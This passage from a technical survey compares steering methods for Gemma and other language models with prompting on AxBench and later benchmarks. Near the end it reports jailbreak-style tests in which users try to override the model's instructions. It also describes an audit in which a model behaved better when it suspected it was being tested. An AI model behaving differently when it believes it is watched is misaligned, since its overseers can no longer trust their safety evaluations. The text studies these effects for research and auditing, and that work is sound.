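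The steering scores are much further apart. By the arithmetic above, at least 83% of the SAE's answers scored 0, compared with at least 76% for DiffMean, 46% for ReFT-r1 and 11% for prompting. The paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", is accurate, but DiffMean beat the SAE by a modest margin, and both failed most of the time. Win rates, which compare two methods concept by concept, lead to the same conclusion. ReFT-r1 had a win rate of 81.8% against the SAE, while DiffMean's was only 58.7%.

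Researchers soon disagreed about whether the labels allowed a fair test of SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report SAE scores close to LoRA's, using features they selected and labelled with supervision.

The supervised steering vector's score seems to reflect a training failure more than a weakness in the method. When Yang and colleagues trained one on the 2B model with newly generated data, it raised the concept rating by 0.71 points, about as much as ReFT-r1 (0.68). But it lowered instruction-following by 0.54 points and fluency by 0.35, compared with 0.32 and 0.21 for ReFT-r1.

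### Detecting a concept and steering it

Methods that detect concepts well don't always steer well. The probe is one of the worst steering methods, although it is among the best at detection. SAE-A detects far better than the plain SAE but steers no better. Similarly, in the pyvene group's earlier gender experiment, probes could detect information at places where changing it had little effect.

A small example shows how this can happen even when the model does use the concept. Suppose a representation has two entries. The concept adds c to the first, and something unrelated adds n to both, so h = (c + n, n). The best detector is w = (1, −1), because its dot product with h is (c + n) − n = c. But the concept only moves the representation along (1, 0), which is the direction DiffMean finds if n averages out. Steering with (1, −1) would also lower the second entry, which the concept doesn't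 affect. A probe trained on representations with thousands of entries can learn many such corrections, which help with classification but are harmful or irrelevant for steering.

This explanation doesn't cover SAE-A, which uses one direction for detection and another for steering. SAE-A selects a feature based only on when it is active, not on how adding its decoder direction changes the output.

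ReFT-r1 is the only method in the table that does reasonably well at both tasks with a single direction, presumably because its loss rewards both. Wu and colleagues chose training settings by detection performance, so the methods that learn a direction might have steered somewhat better with settings chosen for steering.

### What prompting beat

Prompting outscored ReFT-r1 by only 0.14 on the 2B model but by 0.56 on the 9B model. A plausible reason is that the larger model follows written instructions better, which doesn't help a vector added at one layer. Two models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

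LoReFT came second overall, beat LoRA, and matched prompting on the 2B model. Wu and colleagues class it as finetuning, although it edits representations rather than weights. If it counts as a representation method, the usual summary that representation methods lost is too simple, because editing representations did better in this test than updating weights.

The poor results came from a narrower class of methods, those that add one vector at one layer. In Yang and colleagues' re-run, LoReFT learned rank-4 edits in each of four layers, whereas ReFT-r1 had a single direction. LoReFT's edits also depend on the input, and its training has no detection goal. But nobody has shown what its subspaces represent, and finding directions that people can interpret was one of the main reasons to steer through representations.

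The group makes a good practical case for learning directions from labelled data. It released dictionaries of DiffMean and ReFT-r1 directions for about 16,000 concepts, the size of a small SAE. The training data cost under a cent per concept, or less than $160 for such a dictionary. SAEs still have the advantage that they can find concepts nobody thought to list, and the group took its 16,000 concepts from SAE labels.

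### How far the results reach

A machine judge produced all the steering ratings. Yang and colleagues report that the AxBench group checked it by having five people each rate 30 answers. The judge's ratings correlated with people's about as well as people's correlated with each other, but both correlations were moderate (0.58 and 0.57). *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a later steering benchmark, reports a higher correlation of 0.87 between its judge's ratings and people's concept ratings on 432 answers. Random errors in AxBench's ratings cannot explain gaps as large as those between prompting and DiffMean, but they make small differences between methods hard to trust.

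The ratings also measure less than their names suggest. For the instruction rating, the judge considers only whether the answer is on topic, "regardless of grammar, coherence, or informativeness", so a bread recipe with the wrong quantities can get full marks. Answers are limited to 128 tokens, so the test cannot show whether an effect lasts or whether the text becomes incoherent in longer answers.

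Yang and colleagues partly addressed this by also measuring general knowledge, maths, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. On the same two Gemma models, no steering method they tested expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on AxBench's narrow measure of side effects, at least for these models.

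The choice of concepts limits the conclusions more seriously. AxBench takes its concepts from SAE labels, which mostly describe topics and kinds of wording, such as code with syntax errors. An instruction-tuned model can readily mention a bridge when asked, but it might fail to show honesty, or a tendency to pursue a hidden goal, however clearly the prompt requests it. AxBench provides little evidence about such traits.

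The test also favors prompting. Google had trained these Gemma models to follow written instructions, and every trial uses a cooperative instruction. Wu and colleagues cite jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its instructions, as a reason to want alternatives to prompting, but the January 2025 test includes none.

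## Attempts to close the gap with prompting (May 2025 to November 2026)

Steering's poor results on AxBench turned out to be partly due to wrongly labeled SAE features and badly trained steering vectors, rather than to a limit of steering itself.

### Better labels for SAE features

In the AxBench paper, Wu and colleagues conceded that the SAEs scored poorly at least partly because of their machine-written labels. The labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. They also describe the texts that activate a feature, whereas steering depends on how the feature affects the output.

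Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured these two things separately. For each feature, they used the model's output matrix to list the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model read the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how far the highest-ranked token on the list rose as a candidate for the next token. Computing the output score takes one run of the model and no examples of the concept.

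Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One layer-8 feature responds to the word "primary" (input score 0.82), but its output score is almost zero, and turning it up far enough just makes the model repeat "school". A layer-22 feature for hair has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When it is turned up to a suitable strength, the model writes a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess. This fits AxBench's finding that SAE-A, which picks features only by when they are active, steers poorly.

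On AxBench's concepts for the 9B model, dropping features with an output score below 0.1 raised the SAE's steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare against AxBench's published scores (0.191 and 0.140), which their features had already beaten before filtering. They used a different judge and different instructions, and they combined the ratings more leniently. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages over the answers, while Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over the answers first and then took the harmonic mean. If one answer mentions the concept but ignores the instruction (2, 0, 2) and another does the reverse (0, 2, 2), AxBench's method gives the pair 0, while theirs gives 1.2, the harmonic mean of the averages 1, 1 and 2.

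Averaging first always gives an equal or higher score, so the only safe comparison is between the paper's own filtered and unfiltered features. Filtering also drops concepts, because a low output score is a reason to reject a feature but doesn't identify a better one for the same concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels instead. They recorded how often each SAE feature was active in posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and matched the features to the tags that users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They kept only common tags, and only features above a minimum output score, and took the 50 best matches. At layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the matched features for several forums scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA, but below prompting. When they tested 100 random features with the old labels, the scores were close to AxBench's, so a more generous set-up doesn't explain the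 gain.

However, these features were selected, whereas AxBench's were a random sample, and they come from different layers and represent different concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, possibly because they are simpler. And the method needs tagged data, which removes much of the appeal of SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen did not test DiffMean on the same tags, so it is unclear whether training an SAE is the best way to use them.

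The two papers also disagree about how AxBench set steering strength. Jørgensen and Hansen write that it used one strength for all features, which would have been a serious handicap. Arad and colleagues correctly write that it chose a strength for each concept. Wu and colleagues state that they selected the factor "independently for every concept".

Better labels also have limits, because a feature's effect can change with the steering strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examines a feature in Gemma 2 2B whose label described disclaimers about being an AI. At one negative strength, the model stopped producing the disclaimers and instead wrote fluently as a collective "we". Combining features doesn't reliably help either. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), none of the selection methods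 improved steadily as the researchers added more top-ranked features.

### RePS: training on pairs of answers

The Stanford group worked on the training instead. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). AxBench's vectors were trained only to make texts with the concept more probable. RePS trains on 72 pairs of answers per concept. Each pair consists of an ordinary answer y to an instruction x and an answer yᶜ to the same instruction that includes the concept.

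Each training step has two halves. In the first, RePS adds the vector w to the representations, multiplied by a randomly chosen positive steering factor, and computes

Δ⁺ = (β/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x) − (1/|y|) log p(y | x)

Here p is the probability under the edited model, and |y| is the number of tokens in y. Training raises Δ⁺, so the edited model comes to prefer the answer with the concept. The weight β is the ordinary answer's log probability minus the concept answer's, both measured in the unedited model, with a minimum of 1. RePS therefore pushes harder towards concepts that were less likely before the edit. For example, if the unedited model gives the ordinary answer a log probability of −50 and the concept answer −150, then β is 100.

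In the second half, RePS removes the direction from the representations and trains the model to prefer the ordinary answer:

h − (ReLU(h · w)/‖w‖²) w

With h = (1, 2, 3) and w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), h · w is 2.2, and the result is (−0.32, 0.24, 3), which has no component along w. If h · w is negative, h stays the same. This half trains w to represent the concept, so that removing the component along w from h also removes the concept.

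RePS is called "reference-free" because it uses the unedited model only to set β. BiPO, an earlier method that also trained vectors on pairs, measures every probability relative to the unedited model, which keeps the edited model close to it. Wu and colleagues argue that this constraint is bad for steering, since an unedited model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming.

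The table gives steering scores on AxBench's concepts. The ordinary loss is the one AxBench used, and the last two columns show LoRA and LoReFT trained with RePS.

| Gemma model and layer | Prompting | Vector, ordinary loss | Vector, RePS | LoRA, RePS | LoReFT, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.798 | 0.758 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
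| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 0.631 | 0.757 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 0.633 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | 1.219 | 1.230 | 0.950 | 0.651 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | 1.228 | 1.269 | 0.982 | 0.436 |

A single vector at layer 10 beat prompting on the smallest model, but prompting stayed well ahead on the larger ones. LoReFT did worse as the models grew, and Wu and colleagues suggest that a more thorough search for training settings might help. The Gemma 3 tests used 100 concepts and longer answers, so their scores aren't comparable with those for Gemma 2.

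The column for the ordinary loss is perhaps the most important. AxBench's supervised steering vector had scored 0.024 on the 9B model at layer 20. The new vector, trained with nearly the same loss and making the same kind of edit, scored 0.788, and RePS added only 0.104 to that. Most of the improvement therefore came from the training set-up, which now included sampled steering factors and a search over 72 combinations of settings.

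*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* helps explain why. AxBench trained its supervised vector v with the steering factor α fixed at 1. But the Adam optimiser, the usual choice for training, changes each number by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. To train the edit αv efficiently in a model of width n, the paper recommends steps proportional to 1/√n for the entries of v and to √n for α. At a width of 4,096, those factors are 1/64 and 64. Training α and v together this way removes the need to search for a steering factor for each concept afterwards. On AxBench, vectors trained this way and added to only a few prompt tokens beat vectors added to the whole text.

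### Imitating what a prompt does

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how a steering prompt changes a model's representations. They had a model write an answer with the prompt, ran the same answer through the model without it, and subtracted the second set of representations from the first to get the prompt's effect at each token. The effect was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas a standard steering vector adds the same amount at every token.

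Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement, lets the strength vary:

h + α · ReLU(h · w + b) · z

The vector z sets the direction of the edit, and w and b determine its size at each token. If h · w + b is 2 at one token and −1 at another, the edit adds 2αz to the first and nothing to the second, whereas ReFT-r1 adds the same amount to every token. Heyman and Vandeputte train the edit either to reproduce the prompt's effect on the representations or to make the prompted answers more probable. They can also discard answers in which the prompt failed, so the method may outperform the prompt it imitates.

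It did so on AxBench, with a best score of 1.120 at layer 20 of the 9B model, compared with 1.075 for prompting. The lead is small, and the prompting score is identical to AxBench's from January 2025, so a better prompt might outscore the method. Still, prompting no longer beats every method that edits representations. The training data come from successful prompts, however, so the method offers little help with behaviour that no prompt can produce.

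In November 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić tested an even simpler edit in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. Their shift adapter learns one vector per layer and adds it at every token, whatever the input. On AxBench with Gemma 2 2B, it scored 0.867, compared with 0.914 for LoRA and 0.21 for a difference of averages. The protocol differed from AxBench's, under which LoRA had scored only 0.64 on this model, so these scores are comparable only with each other. Across 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks and 18 models, the shift adapter averaged 0.746 and LoRA 0.745.

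This supports the lesson from RePS that a fixed vector can steer well when trained. But a constant vector seems able to bring out only what a model already computes. When the task was to count the vowels in a list of made-up words, Gröger and colleagues could not read the answer from the untrained model's representations, and the shift adapter stayed near chance on all four models. LoRA did somewhat better on the two models where they tried it.

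### Suppression, attacks and cost

A steering vector can also suppress a concept in the answer if the steering factor is negative. To score suppression, Wu and colleagues replaced the concept rating c with 2 − c and rewrote the instructions so that they would elicit the concept. The competing prompt told the model to avoid the concept.

They then repeated the test with 20 rules about the form of the answer and with users who tried to override that prompt. In the table, the prompt comes before the user's message, and the vectors are RePS vectors.

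| Gemma model and layer | Prompt, normal use | Vector, normal use | Prompt, under attack | Vector, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 1.397 | 1.205 | 0.774 | 0.808 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 1.396 | 0.929 | 0.774 | 0.557 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.447 | 1.100 | 0.561 | 0.952 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.431 | 0.834 | 0.561 | 0.518 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.297 | 1.035 | 0.427 | 0.870 |
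| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.258 | 1.031 | 0.275 | 0.734 |

Prompting was better than the vector in normal use on every model. Under attack, prompting's score fell as the models got larger, probably because a model that follows instructions well also follows the attacker's instructions. The vector held up better on the larger models, but not at the later layer of either Gemma 2 model.

A second attack filled the prompt with many examples of the forbidden behaviour. On the 12B model, the vector did much better than a prompt placed before the user's message and about as well as one placed after it, although the later prompt sometimes leaked into the answers. This is the best evidence for an advantage over prompting, since a vector is not an instruction that a user can tell the model to ignore. But a score of 0.734 out of 2 indicates a weak defence, and Wu and colleagues compared the vector only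 with prompts, not with output filters or extra safety training.

Saving computation is a weaker argument for steering. Wu argued in July 2025 that prompts also take little computation, and a rough calculation supports this. A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights and multiplies by each of them once per token. Attending to a steering prompt of p tokens adds about 2pd multiplications per layer. With p = 100 and d = 4,096, that is 0.4% more computation for each generated token. A server can also process the prompt once and reuse the stored result. Adding a vector takes even less computation, but the saving is small unless the prompt is very long.

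### Tests beyond AxBench

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* argues that AxBench's concepts are often too fine-grained and are not organised by domain. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tests steering on more practical tasks, using 8- and 9-billion-parameter models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

Prompting got models to follow rules about the form of an answer, such as writing in lowercase or in a single sentence, 90% to 96% of the time, while the best steering method for each model succeeded 28% to 39% of the time. No steering method got a model to end its answer with a given sentence. Steering along a direction can apparently make a style more likely, but it is a poor way to specify exact words.

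Steering did slightly better than prompting on long tasks that required software tools. On Qwen, the best steering method completed 10.5% of the tasks, compared with 9.5% for prompting. On Llama, it completed 7.0%, compared with 4.7%. On Gemma, steering completed seven of 600 tasks and prompting completed six. Cai and colleagues tried several steering methods on each model, which made it more likely that the best one would beat prompting by chance. They also left out RePS and other vectors trained to change the output. Their results are a reason for caution about the older methods, which many people still use, but they don't show how the newer ones would do.

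### Steering in a pre-release audit

Steering can be useful even when it doesn't outperform prompting. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Anthropic describes using steering to check the model's safety tests. The model often said that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on that suspicion. Researchers found directions related to the suspicion and suppressed them during the tests. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more often.

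A prompt is badly suited to this job because telling a model that a situation is real may make it more suspicious. But the edit could also cause bad behaviour by damaging the model. One check is to make equally large edits in random directions, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that this can be misleading. When they suppressed three SAE features together in a small Qwen model, 7 of 72 answers contained placeholder text instead of content. Random edits that distorted the representations by the same amount did this in only 6 of 2,400 answers. An auditor would therefore also want to suppress unrelated but meaningful features to see whether they have the same effect.
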